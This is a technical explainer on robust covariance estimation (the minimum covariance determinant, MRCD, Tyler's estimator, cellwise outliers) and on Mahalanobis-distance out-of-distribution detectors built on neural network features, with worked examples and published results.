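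The results on real data were more modest. Fourteen radio sensors in a laboratory recorded the signal strength between every ordered pair every half second, giving 182 features. The task was to detect whether someone was in the room, as was true for 327 of the 3,127 readings. With 200 training readings, several competitors beat the version that assumed anomalies were equally likely in all directions. The version that assumed anomalies were shaped like the data roughly tied for best with Ledoit and Wolf's nonlinear shrinkage. Robinson and Latimer suspect that correlated, heavy-tailed readings violated their model, and they note that it is impossible to tell from a single test point which assumption about the anomalies is correct. Without knowing that, their results give little reason to prefer the specialised formula to ordinary nonlinear shrinkage.

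Designers can at least check whether a covariance estimator lets the detector catch unusual combinations of familiar values. They can replace each feature of a held-out point with the value from a different training example, which keeps every value familiar but breaks the correlations. For the thermometers, the detector with the true covariance flags about 35% of these scrambled readings at a 1% false-alarm rate. After shrinkage at ρ = 0.89 and recalibration, it flags about 0.3% of them, a lower rate than for genuine readings. The test requires no OOD data, so designers can use it before deployment to compare shrinkage intensities, targets and truncation levels.

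## Robust covariance when the training data contain outliers

Shrinkage compensates for having few training samples, but it assumes that all of them are genuine. A few faulty samples can distort the mean and covariance so much that the detector accepts those samples and any later inputs like them.

If a single feature has twelve training values, three each at -1, 0, 1 and 10, the sample mean is 2.5 and the sample variance is 21. The values at 10 then have a D² of 7.5²/21, or 2.7, well below the 1% chi-square cutoff of 6.63. A fit to only the other nine values has mean 0 and variance 0.75, and gives the value 10 a D² of 133.

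### Masking, swamping and breakdown

Statisticians call this effect masking. Outliers distort the fit enough to bring their own distances below the cutoff. Moving the three outliers further away does not make them detectable. The variance grows with the square of their distance, so their D² approaches 2.75 from below.

In a large dataset where a share ε of the points sits at one distant location, the limit on those points' squared Mahalanobis distance is (1 - ε)/ε, whatever the number of features. The chi-square cutoff rises with the number of features, so masking gets easier in high dimensions. With one feature, a cluster must contain about 13% of the data to stay below the 1% cutoff however far away it is. With 50 features, where the cutoff is 76.2, it needs only 1.3%.

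Swamping is the opposite error, in which a distorted fit makes ordinary points look like outliers. It can happen when outliers tilt the ellipse, or when a method guards against outliers by fitting too narrow a part of the data. In the example, a fit to only the zeros and ones has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.3, so the ordinary value -1 has a D² of 7.5 and fails the test.

The breakdown point measures how much contamination an estimator can withstand. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, define it as the smallest fraction of the points that must be replaced to make the estimate useless. This happens to a mean when it can be moved arbitrarily far, and to a covariance matrix when its largest eigenvalue can grow without limit, which causes masking, or its smallest can shrink to zero, which causes swamping. The sample mean has a breakdown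 point of 1/n, because replacing a single point can move it any distance.

Like the sample covariance, some robust estimators are affine equivariant, which means that any invertible linear change of coordinates transforms the estimate along with the data and leaves D² unchanged. For continuous data, an affine equivariant covariance estimator has a breakdown point of at most about (n - p + 1)/(2n). This limit is close to 50% when n is much larger than p, but only about 40% with five samples per feature and 25% with two.

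### The minimum covariance determinant

Peter Rousseeuw introduced the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) in 1984. It uses the mean and covariance of the h points, out of n, whose sample covariance has the smallest determinant. A small determinant means a small ellipsoid, so these are the h most tightly packed points. With one feature, the determinant is the variance. For h = 6 in the example, the MCD selects the three zeros and either the three ones or the three minus ones, which have the same variance.

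The subset must leave out all the outliers, so n - h should be at least their number. Setting h to about half of n gives the highest breakdown point, and h = 0.75n lowers it to about 25%. A smaller subset also makes the estimate noisier. Statisticians express this as efficiency: an estimator with an efficiency of 6% needs 1,000 points to match the precision of the sample covariance with 60. Hubert and colleagues give these large-sample efficiencies for the estimated variances of Gaussian data:

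| Features | MCD, h = 0.5n | MCD, h = 0.75n | MCD, h = 0.5n, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 26.2% | 45.5% |
| 10 | 20.5% | 45.9% | 82% |

The reweighting in the last column readmits most of the good points that the subset left out.

Hubert and colleagues demonstrate the method on 59 Italian wines. For two constituents, malic acid and proline, the ordinary distances show only three mild outliers, while the robust distances clearly show eight. The ordinary correlation between malic acid and proline is -0.37, but the robust correlation is 0.10, so the outliers had created an apparent trend. With all 13 constituents, seven wines stand out clearly by robust distance, but none do by ordinary distance.

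### How FAST-MCD searches

For 100 points and h = 50, there are about 10²⁹ possible subsets, far too many to check. Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen published a practical approximation, FAST-MCD, in 1999. It relies on the concentration step, or C-step:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the current subset of h points.
2. Compute the squared distances of all n points from this fit.
3. Make the h points with the smallest distances the new subset.

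Suppose the search in the example starts from -1, 0, 0, 1, 10 and 10, which have mean 3.3 and variance 27. The six values nearest to 3.3 are the three ones and the three zeros, so one step reduces the variance to 0.3.

Replacing the old subset with the new one can never raise the determinant of the covariance. Let S₁ and S₂ be the covariances of the old and new subsets, computed by dividing by h. The squared distances of the old subset's points from their own fit average exactly p. The new subset contains the h points with the smallest distances under that fit, so its average is at most p. This average equals tr(S₁⁻¹S₂) plus a nonnegative term for the shift in the mean, so the p eigenvalues of S₁⁻¹S₂ average at most 1. Their geometric mean can't exceed their arithmetic mean, so their product, |S₂|/|S₁|, is also at most 1.

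Since there are finitely many subsets, the steps must eventually stop, but they may stop at a subset that doesn't have the smallest variance. If the search starts from the three ones and three tens, the subset's mean is 5.5. All six values are 4.5 from that mean and the others are further, so the subset never changes and its variance stays at 24.3.

FAST-MCD tries many random starts. For each one, it computes the mean and covariance of p + 1 random points, because a set that small is more likely to be free of outliers than a set of h points. It then selects the h points with the smallest Mahalanobis distances under that mean and covariance. The algorithm applies two C-steps to each of these subsets, keeps the ten with the lowest covariance determinants, and repeats C-steps on only those ten until they stop changing.

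Random starts become less reliable as the dimension grows. If a quarter of the points are outliers, 11 random points in 10 dimensions are all clean 4% of the time, so 500 starts would almost certainly include a clean one. In 50 dimensions, 51 random points are all clean about 4 times in 10 million. C-steps can recover from a contaminated start, as in the example, but are not guaranteed to. A later version, DetMCD, replaces the random starts with six fixed ones built from quantities such as rank correlations, so it gives the same result every time.

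### Scale correction and reweighting

The h most concentrated points vary less than the whole distribution. FAST-MCD compensates by multiplying their covariance by a consistency factor, which for Gaussian data is

c = α / P(χ²(p+2) ≤ q)

Here α is h/n, χ²(p+2) is a chi-square variable with p + 2 degrees of freedom, and q is the α quantile of the chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. With one feature and α = 0.5, the factor is 7.0. It raises the variance in the example from 0.3 to 2.1, so the D² of the value -1 falls from 7.5 to 1.1, which removes the swamping. The value 10 still has a D² of 43.

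The reweighting step then keeps every point whose D² is below the 97.5% chi-square value (5.02 for one feature) and recomputes the mean and covariance from those points. In the example, it keeps the nine inner values, which gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.75 before a small final correction to the scale.

The result still depends on the initial h, because the first fit determines which points pass. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) warns that reweighting with a subjective cutoff can greatly underestimate or overestimate the number of outliers. Li and Jin (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, choose h from the data instead. For each h, they record the distance of the nearest point outside the subset, and stop at the first clear peak.

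In the twelve-value example, the squared distance of the nearest value outside the subset, without scale corrections, is 1.8 at h = 8, 133 at h = 9 and 7.6 at h = 10. It peaks at h = 9, where the subset contains all the inner values and no outliers. On measurements of 100 counterfeit Swiss banknotes, Li and Jin's rule gave h = 85 and kept 85 notes after reweighting, compared with 79 and 82 for two standard fixed choices of h. The choice of h therefore affects how many notes are kept, but these counts can't establish which choice is right because nobody knows which counterfeits are true outliers.

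### Cutoffs for robust distances

Hubert and colleagues report that the chi-square cutoff often flags too many points. The raw MCD covariance is much noisier than an ordinary one from the same data, so estimation error causes even more false alarms than usual. Hardin and Rocke (2005), in *The Distribution of Robust Distances*, found the approximation poor even in quite large samples. For points outside the MCD subset they proposed an F distribution:

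D² ~ [pm / (m - p + 1)] F(p, m - p + 1)

The number m expresses the noise in the MCD covariance as an equivalent sample size. In large samples, m is n times the estimator's efficiency. For 200 points, 10 features and h at about half of n, this formula gives an m of roughly 41, which the small-sample correction raises to about 52. The 97.5% cutoff is then about 28, compared with 20.5 from the chi-square distribution. By this approximation, the chi-square cutoff flags roughly 10% of clean points instead of the intended 2.5%.

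Hardin and Rocke developed the formula using the subset size that gives the highest breakdown point, and Green and Martin (2017) examined whether it holds for larger subsets. Cerioli (2010) derived a separate approximation for distances from the reweighted MCD, which most software returns. With too few samples, m - p + 1 can be zero or negative, which leaves the F distribution undefined.

Heavy tails also affect the scale of the covariance estimate. With two features and h = 0.5n, the consistency factor is 3.26 for Gaussian data and 4.97 for a multivariate t distribution with five degrees of freedom. Using the Gaussian factor on such t-distributed data would therefore make every D² about 50% too large. Cerioli, Perrotta and Torti (2026), in *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails*, simulated t-distributed samples of 50 to 500 points with two to eight features. Even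 the correct factor for the t distribution left some bias in finite samples, so they fitted further corrections to the covariance and the cutoffs.

Setting the cutoff from held-out data avoids these approximations, but it works only if the held-out data are clean. If 10% of the held-out points are distant outliers, a cutoff that accepts 99% of held-out points also accepts most of the outliers.

### Robustness with few samples

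If h is no larger than p, the covariance of every subset of h samples is singular, so all the determinants are zero and the MCD cannot rank the subsets. With h near n/2, the method therefore needs n to exceed about 2p. Hubert and colleagues recommend n above 5p to avoid excessive noise, or more than 3,840 samples for 768 features.

Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2017), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, combine the subset search with shrinkage. Their method, the MRCD, first standardises each feature by its median and a robust measure of spread. It then looks for the subset H that minimises the determinant of

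ρT + (1 - ρ)c S_H

where S_H is the sample covariance of the subset, c the consistency factor and T a target, usually the identity matrix. As with ordinary shrinkage, the result is invertible even if S_H is singular. Boudt and colleagues prove that a version of the C-step never raises its determinant.

The MRCD uses the smallest shrinkage weight ρ that keeps the largest eigenvalue no more than 50 times the smallest. A subset that already meets this limit gets no shrinkage. For the two thermometers the ratio is 19, so the MRCD does not shrink their correlation and can still detect a disagreement between them that heavy Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage would hide.

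The limit of 50 does not account for sampling error. In the earlier example with 50 features and 100 samples, the MRCD would apply no shrinkage, even though new points had about twice the squared distance they should. The MRCD guarantees a usable inverse, but the cutoff still needs calibration on clean data.

Boudt and colleagues tested the MRCD on 500 simulated Gaussian datasets per setting. They placed the outliers 50 units from the mean, along the direction in which the clean data varied least. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated covariance for 200 samples and 400 features.

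| Outliers in training data | MRCD, h = 0.5n | MRCD, h = 0.75n | Ledoit-Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0083 | 0.0053 | 0.0007 |
| 20% | 0.0097 | 0.0062 | 2.98 |
| 40% | 0.0106 | 0.578 | 14.7 |

Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage was the most accurate on clean data but failed badly with 20% outliers. The MRCD with h = 0.75n failed with 40% outliers because its subset could no longer exclude all of them.

The estimators' errors differ much less for the precision matrix, which the distance uses. With 20% outliers, the mean squared error was 0.061 for the MRCD with h = 0.75n and 0.064 for Ledoit-Wolf. This error is averaged over all the entries, so it may hide a serious error in the one direction where the outliers lie. The simulations did not measure detection.

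Boudt and colleagues tested the minimum regularized covariance determinant (MRCD) estimator on infrared spectra of 39 gasoline samples, measured at 226 wavelengths. Six of the samples contained added ethanol. The researchers increased h, the number of samples used to compute the estimate, one at a time and saw the estimate change abruptly at h = 34, so they chose 33. All six samples with ethanol then stood out by their robust distances. *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD* (2020) extends the method to data whose bulk is not elliptical.

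### Tyler's estimator with shrinkage

The MCD search either includes a point or leaves it out. An estimator that David Tyler proposed in 1987 includes every point but disregards how far out it lies. For deviations xₖ from a known centre, the estimate Σ̂ is the solution of

Σ̂ = (p/n) × the sum over k of xₖxₖᵀ / (xₖᵀΣ̂⁻¹xₖ)

Each term is a sample's usual contribution to the covariance, divided by its own squared Mahalanobis distance. Multiplying xₖ by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the estimate stays the same. The equation determines the covariance only up to a constant factor, so the detector's cutoff has to be set from data. The algorithm solves the equation by substituting an initial guess into the right-hand side, computing a better estimate, and repeating.

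Suppose 90% of the points come from two uncorrelated Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 10% are all at (100, 0). The sample covariance computed around 0 gives the first feature about 1,100 times the variance of the second, while Tyler's estimator gives it 1.56 times.

This protection limits the influence of each point but not the combined influence of many points in the same direction. If more than 1/p of the samples lie in exactly the same direction from the centre, the equation has no solution. For 182 features, that share is 0.55%. The equation also has no solution when n is smaller than p, because the right-hand side is then singular.

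Chen, Wiesel and Hero (2010), in *Robust Shrinkage Estimation of High-dimensional Covariance Matrices*, add shrinkage to each iteration. They multiply the right-hand side by 1 - ρ, add ρI, and rescale the result so that its eigenvalues average 1. They prove that the iterations converge to the same matrix from any valid starting matrix, for any n and p. They choose ρ by the same criterion as Ledoit and Wolf.

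In simulations of 100 correlated features drawn from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a robust covariance estimator was far more accurate than Ledoit-Wolf. On Gaussian data, it was almost as accurate as a shrinkage method designed for such data.

Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment described earlier on detecting people in a laboratory with radio sensors. A t distribution fitted to one of the 182 series of readings had about two degrees of freedom, which means very heavy tails. They estimated the covariance from 200 randomly chosen readings, about 10% of which were taken while someone was present. They then used D² to detect activity over the whole recording.

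Over 200 random choices of training readings, their estimator detected activity best on average, followed by Ledoit-Wolf, Tyler's estimator without shrinkage and the sample covariance. When they trained on a block of 200 readings with nobody present, Ledoit-Wolf did almost as well as their estimator. This suggests that much of the advantage came from resisting the anomalous training readings, although the readings were also heavy-tailed. In this room, the robust method would have helped little if a clean training period had been available.

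### Single bad values

Both the MCD and Tyler's estimator treat a whole sample as the unit of contamination. In many datasets, the errors are individual values, such as one faulty sensor reading in an otherwise good row. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026), in *Cellwise Outliers*, call these cellwise outliers, as opposed to casewise ones. If each value is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability that a row of p values contains at least one bad value is

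1 - (1 - ε)ᵖ

If 5% of values are bad and the errors occur independently, 51% of rows with 14 features contain at least one bad value, as do 97% of rows with 70 features. With 768 features, one bad value in a thousand contaminates 54% of rows. The MCD needs a majority of rows to be clean, so it can fail even when 99.9% of the values are correct.

Hubert and colleagues prove that every affine equivariant covariance estimator has a cellwise breakdown point of at most about 1/p, where p is the number of features. With ten features, for example, someone could alter the first feature in a tenth of the rows, the second feature in another tenth, and so on, until the ten values in every row add up to the same number. Only 10% of each feature's values have changed, but the data now lie in a hyperplane and the covariance is singular. An estimator that resists bad cells has to treat the recorded features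 differently from linear mixtures of them, so it can't be affine equivariant.

A range check on each feature finds only some of the bad cells. In a dataset of 297 cars, one model had an impossible acceleration time of 0 seconds to 60 miles per hour. The recorded width of the Fiat 500 Abarth was within the normal range, but was too small given the car's top speed and acceleration. The Detect Deviating Cells algorithm flagged this width by predicting each value from the other features.

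Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2022), in *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator*, adapt the MCD to outliers in individual cells. Their method, cellMCD, alternates between flagging suspicious cells and re-estimating the mean and covariance with the flagged cells treated as missing. A penalty for each flagged cell discourages excessive flagging, and by default the method must keep at least 75% of the values of every feature. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) notes that aggressive flagging gives more protection against bad cells, but keeping more cells gives a more precise estimate when few are bad.

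According to Hubert and colleagues, most cellwise covariance estimators that need more samples than features are practical only up to about 20 dimensions. For higher dimensions, they describe cellRCov, which estimates the main directions of variation robustly and regularises the covariance of what remains.

These methods suit raw measurements better than neural network features. A network mixes its inputs, so one bad input value can alter all 768 features and leave no clean cells in the row. A designer who expects faulty sensors should look for bad cells before the data enter the network.

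### When the minority is legitimate

Using a robust estimator means assuming that the points far from the majority are errors. Hubert and colleagues point out that they may be valuable information. Suppose the twelve values in the opening example are room temperatures relative to a thermostat setting, and the three tens come from a heater that runs a quarter of the time. The MCD produces the same fit as before, and the detector raises an alarm whenever the heater is on. Choosing h from the data doesn't help, because a peak in the distances shows only that a group is separate from the rest.

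Raising the cutoff on D² to 133 would make the detector accept the heater readings, but it would also admit every temperature from -10 to 10, including many the room has never had. A better solution is to give each operating condition its own mean, provided that someone recognises the small group as a condition.

Binary features increase the danger. The MCD theory assumes that fewer than h points lie in any one hyperplane. If a warning light is on in 10% of the training cases and h is 0.75n, the other 90% all have the same value for that feature. Any subset of h of those cases has a covariance determinant of zero, the lowest possible, so the MCD selects one and estimates zero variance for the light. Any later case with the light on then has an infinite distance, unless the software substitutes a pseudo-inverse, which leaves the light out of the distance.

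The data alone can't show whether a minority of points are errors, so someone has to examine the points that the robust fit rejects. It often helps to check where and when they were recorded. Rejected readings should be discarded if they all come from one broken sensor, but if they all come from night-time operation, the designer should keep them in the training set and probably needs to collect more.

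## Class-conditional distances on neural network features

When the training examples have class labels, a detector can use a separate mean for each class and doesn't have to infer which small groups are legitimate. Most such detectors use the features of a neural network classifier.

Each layer of such a network turns the numbers from the previous layer into a new list, called the input's feature vector at that layer. The last layer computes one number per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's features plus a constant. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives the class probabilities. Detectors usually use the penultimate layer, which has 512 features in ResNet-34, a common image classifier.

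Training pushes the classes apart, so the features form roughly one cluster per class, and a single Gaussian fits them badly. In the earlier example with clusters at (-5, 0) and (5, 0), the pooled Gaussian accepted both the empty midpoint and the point (10, 0). A detector that measures distance from the nearer cluster's mean, using the clusters' own covariance, rejects both points because their D² of 25 exceeds the 1% cutoff of 9.21.

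### Class means and a tied covariance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this idea into the detector from which most later versions start. It takes a trained classifier as it is. Write f(x) for the feature vector of input x, n_c for the number of training examples in class c and n for the total. The detector computes

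μ_c = (1/n_c) × the sum of f(xᵢ) over class c

Σ̂ = (1/n) × the sum over all training examples of (f(xᵢ) - μ_c)(f(xᵢ) - μ_c)ᵀ

where μ_c is the mean of the example's own class. Σ̂ is the tied covariance. The score of a new input is its squared distance from the nearest class mean:

D²(x) = min over c of (f(x) - μ_c)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (f(x) - μ_c)

The classifier's largest softmax probability, the obvious alternative score, can fail to identify points far from every class. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, show why, using two one-dimensional classes with means -2 and 2 and variance 1. At 0, only two standard deviations from either mean, the top probability is 0.5, the lowest possible. At 10, eight standard deviations from the nearer mean, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ below 1. The Mahalanobis score reverses this ranking, with a D² of 4 at 0 and 64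 at 10.

Even if the Gaussian model holds, the smallest distance only approximates the right score. The density of a mixture of equally common classes is proportional to the sum of exp(-D_c²/2) over all classes, and the smallest distance keeps only the largest term. The difference rarely matters with many features. If the two smallest squared distances are 500 and 520, the second term is e⁻¹⁰ times the first, or about 0.005%. Morteza and Li tested the full sum on a CIFAR-100 network and got an average FPR95 of 57.03% over six OOD datasets, compared with 57.01% for the smallest distance.

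### The gradient step and the sum over layers

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first changes the input slightly before scoring it:

x′ = x - ε sign(∇D²(x))

The gradient ∇D² shows how D² changes with each pixel. The step moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction brings the input closer to its nearest class mean. To a first approximation, D² falls by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The step can therefore improve the ranking only if D² falls by different amounts for in-distribution and OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues found experimentally that the step separated the two groups better, but they did not derive this from the Gaussian model.

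The second refinement uses several layers. At each chosen layer ℓ, the detector averages each feature over the positions in the image, computes class means and a tied covariance, takes a gradient step for that layer, and finds the smallest distance. The final score is

α₁D₁² + α₂D₂² + … + α_L D_L²

Logistic regression fits the weights α to separate in-distribution images from negative examples. Features from earlier layers often detected OOD images better than the final features, and a layer that doesn't help can get a weight near zero.

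### From Gaussian classes to softmax, and back

The case for using Gaussians with a tied covariance on these features runs as follows:

1. If the classes are Gaussian with a tied covariance, the probability of each class given the features is a softmax of linear functions of the features.
2. A neural network classifier computes its class probabilities as a softmax of linear functions of its penultimate features.
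3. So those features "might also follow the class-conditional Gaussian distribution".

The first premise is a theorem. Write z for the feature vector and π_c for the share of class c. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given z is proportional to π_c exp(-D_c²/2), and the squared distance expands to

D_c² = zᵀΣ⁻¹z - 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. This leaves a softmax with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and constants -½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + ln π_c.

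The second premise is true by construction. But the conclusion does not follow, because other distributions also produce a softmax posterior. Course notes from Stanford University give the example of Poisson distributions, which model counts and have a variance equal to their mean. Suppose two equally common classes have Poisson means of 4 and 100. The log of the odds in favour of the second class at a count x is

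x ln(100/4) - (100 - 4) = 3.22x - 96

This is linear in x, so the posterior is exactly a softmax, even though the classes are not Gaussian and have unequal variances (4 and 100).

A detector with a tied covariance would use the average variance, 52. A count of 20 would have a D² of 16²/52 = 4.9 from the first class, below the 1% cutoff of 6.63 for one feature, so the detector would accept it. But 20 is eight standard deviations from each class's mean, using that class's own variance, and in-distribution data would almost never produce it. The detector would also flag about 6% of counts from the second class.

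A softmax posterior is compatible with any overall distribution of the features. For any density p(z), if class c has density p(z)P(c|z)/P(c), where P(c|z) is the softmax probability and P(c) is its average under p, Bayes' rule returns the softmax. Classification depends only on the relative class densities at a point, while OOD detection depends on how high they are. Morteza and Li show that the same problem affects logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a network can learn perfect probabilities from logits that do not track the density.

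Statistics course notes from Northeastern University (2023) and the University of Toronto both explain that logistic regression, the two-class form of softmax, assumes less than the Gaussian model and is more robust when that model is wrong.

### What classification accuracy can show

Lee and colleagues also tested the tied Gaussian model by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. This matched the accuracy of the softmax classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The match was notable because Gaussian classifiers trained from scratch usually do much worse than softmax classifiers. It shows that the tied Gaussian model puts the boundaries between classes in about the right places.

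Accuracy is weak evidence about the density away from those boundaries. In the Poisson example, the nearest-mean rule puts the boundary at 52 instead of 29.8. It still misclassifies fewer than one count in a million, even though the detector accepts a count of 20.

The same happens in real networks. Ahuja and colleagues fitted both tied and separate covariances to an inner layer of a DenseNet, another type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The tied model classified better, with 89.9% accuracy against 88.9%. But its AUROC for detecting SVHN images was 0.511, barely above chance, compared with 0.781 for separate covariances.

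### The 2018 results and the data behind them

The best-known results come from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's house-number images as OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues compared their detector with ODIN, the leading method at the time. ODIN divides the logits by a constant, takes a gradient step that raises the top softmax probability, and uses that probability as the score. In the table, the share of OOD images detected is 100% minus the FPR95.

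| Score | OOD images detected at 95% acceptance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer only | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| with the gradient step | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| with the sum over layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| with both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance did better than the softmax probability but much worse than ODIN, which includes a gradient step. With a gradient step added, the Mahalanobis score reached 92.3%, compared with 86.6% for ODIN.

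Lee and colleagues tuned these refinements for each pair of datasets, choosing ε and the layer weights with 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 OOD images from the same dataset as the OOD test images. The 96.4% therefore comes from a detector tuned on 1,000 house-number images. ODIN had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but neither figure estimates performance on unanticipated inputs.

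Because a designer may have no OOD images, Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with adversarial examples as the negatives. These are in-distribution images with small pixel changes that make the classifier err. The Mahalanobis detector's detection rate for SVHN fell from 96.4% to 75.8%, while ODIN's fell to 40.3%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis rate fell from 91.9% to 41.9%.

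Tuning on the wrong OOD dataset can worsen detection more. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tuned the full detector on one dataset and tested it on another. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the AUROC on LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes, was 0.982 after tuning on LSUN but 0.434, worse than chance, after tuning on SVHN. Tuning on LSUN and testing on SVHN gave 0.925. For a network trained on SVHN, a mismatch hardly affected detection. A designer can't know in advance how much a mismatch will matter.

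More recent comparisons generally use the plain score as the baseline. *MahaVar* (2026) and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) both define it as the distance to the nearest class mean with a tied covariance, without the gradient step or the sum over layers. This version needs no OOD data, but it detected only 54.5% of the house numbers and tends to do worse on near-OOD inputs.

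### One covariance or one per class

A tied covariance reduces the noise of estimating each class's covariance separately from few examples, but it is biased if the classes have different shapes. Suppose a language classifier has 768 features and 150 classes, with ten training examples per class. The tied matrix uses 1,500 deviations from the class means, of which 1,350 (nine per class) are independent. The notes from Northeastern University therefore divide the pooled sum by n - C, the number of examples minus the number of classes, rather than by n.

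With 1,350 independent deviations for 768 features, the tied covariance estimate is invertible but inaccurate. If the data are Gaussian, a new example's average D² from its own class mean is about 1,960, instead of the 768 expected under the true mean and covariance. A covariance estimated separately for each class is far worse, because ten examples give it a rank of at most nine, so at least 759 of its 768 eigenvalues are zero. The 150 separate matrices would have about 44 million entries to estimate, compared with 295,000 for the tied one.

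Separate covariances also need a different score. If the classes share a covariance, the determinant in the Gaussian density is the same for all of them and can be ignored. Otherwise the score for class c has to be

D_c² + ln|Σ_c|

because a class with a wide spread gives small distances to points almost everywhere, and the second term corrects for this. With a singular covariance, the logarithm is minus infinity and the score is meaningless.

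The bias from tying the covariance can be just as real. With separate variances, the count of 20 in the Poisson example has a D² of 64 from both classes, so the detector no longer misses it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, with only three penultimate features so that they could plot them. One class spread mainly along a single axis, unlike the others. They also point out that the softmax argument applies only to the penultimate layer, although Lee and colleagues used a tied covariance at every layer.

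Reducing the number of feature dimensions makes it practical to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Ndiour and colleagues found that the 512 penultimate features had a rank of only 85, and that 29 directions accounted for 99.5% of the variance. A covariance matrix for 29 dimensions has 435 distinct entries, which can be estimated well from 5,000 images per class, but ten per class would be too few.

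Ahuja and colleagues compared the two kinds of covariance at three layers of several image classifiers, after reducing the dimensionality of the features. Separate covariances raised the average AUROC by 1.5 percentage points at the outermost layer, 6.0 at the next and 9.0 at the innermost. Ndiour and colleagues got more mixed results, as these selected AUROCs show.

| Network trained on | Layer | OOD images | Tied, all dimensions | Separate, reduced dimensions |
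|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | outermost | SVHN | 0.952 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | next | LSUN | 0.725 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-100 | outermost | SVHN | 0.736 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | outermost | LSUN | 0.906 | 0.894 |
| SVHN | outermost | CIFAR-10 | 0.923 | 0.968 |

The last two columns differ in both the covariance and the number of dimensions, so the table can't show which of the two changed the results. Ndiour and colleagues also used a separate set of OOD images to decide how many dimensions to keep.

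Separate class covariances seem worth trying when each class has many times more examples than the reduced features have dimensions, especially at inner layers. With ten examples per class, only a tied covariance can be inverted at a useful number of dimensions, and it still needs shrinkage.

### Why low-variance directions detect unfamiliar inputs

Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why the detector worked when its central assumption was implausible. The last layer of a classifier compares features with class weights by inner products, so the features of a class tend to stretch outward from the origin along a ray. Because different classes stretch in different directions, they cannot share one covariance. Features measured in later networks also depart from the Gaussian model.

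They answer that the detector gets most of its power from directions in which this mismatch hardly matters. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and sorted the directions of its 512 penultimate features by variance. The first nine explained about 70% of the variance. A classifier that used only those nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as one that used all 512. A classifier that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

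They then summed the terms c²/λ of the squared distance over subsets of the directions and measured how well each partial sum detected SVHN images.

| Distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nearest class mean, all 512 directions | 0.939 |
| Nearest class mean, directions 10 to 512 | 0.941 |
| Nearest class mean, directions 1 to 9 | 0.881 |
| Euclidean | 0.893 |
| One Gaussian for all classes, all 512 directions | 0.939 |

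Removing the nine directions that carry nearly all the class information did not worsen detection. The single Gaussian, which ignores class labels, performed as well as Lee and colleagues' plain score.

The single Gaussian fits the clusters badly, but this affects few of the 512 feature directions. Ten class means differ along at most nine directions, and after whitening with the tied covariance, the class-conditional and single-Gaussian distances are identical in the other 503. Each whitened direction adds 1 on average to the D² of an in-distribution input from its own class mean, so those nine directions contribute only about 9 out of 512. The single Gaussian failed in the two-dimensional example with two clusters, where the means differed along one of only two directions.

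This further weakens the evidence from classification accuracy. Accuracy depends almost entirely on the first nine directions, while detection depends mostly on the rest, so measuring accuracy barely tests detection.

The remaining directions are useful because OOD inputs vary more along them. A plausible explanation is that training suppresses variation that doesn't help separate the classes, but only for the kinds of input used in training. Kamoi and Kobayashi observed the larger variation but didn't establish its cause, and they compared the partial sums on only one pair of datasets.

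*Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features for Anomaly Detection* (Rippel, Mertens and Merhof, 2020) supports this on a different task, detecting image defects by fitting a Gaussian to the features of normal images. The directions with little variance in normal data were also crucial there for telling normal from anomalous images. A Gaussian fitted to those directions alone retained the detection performance of one fitted to all directions.

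Dimension reduction removes these low-variance directions first, so Ndiour and colleagues also measure the reconstruction error, which is the length of the part of the feature vector that the reduction discards. For the CIFAR-10 network and SVHN, the reconstruction error gave an AUROC of 0.967 at the outermost layer, better than either covariance model. One layer further in, its AUROC was 0.485, so it cannot simply replace the covariance models.

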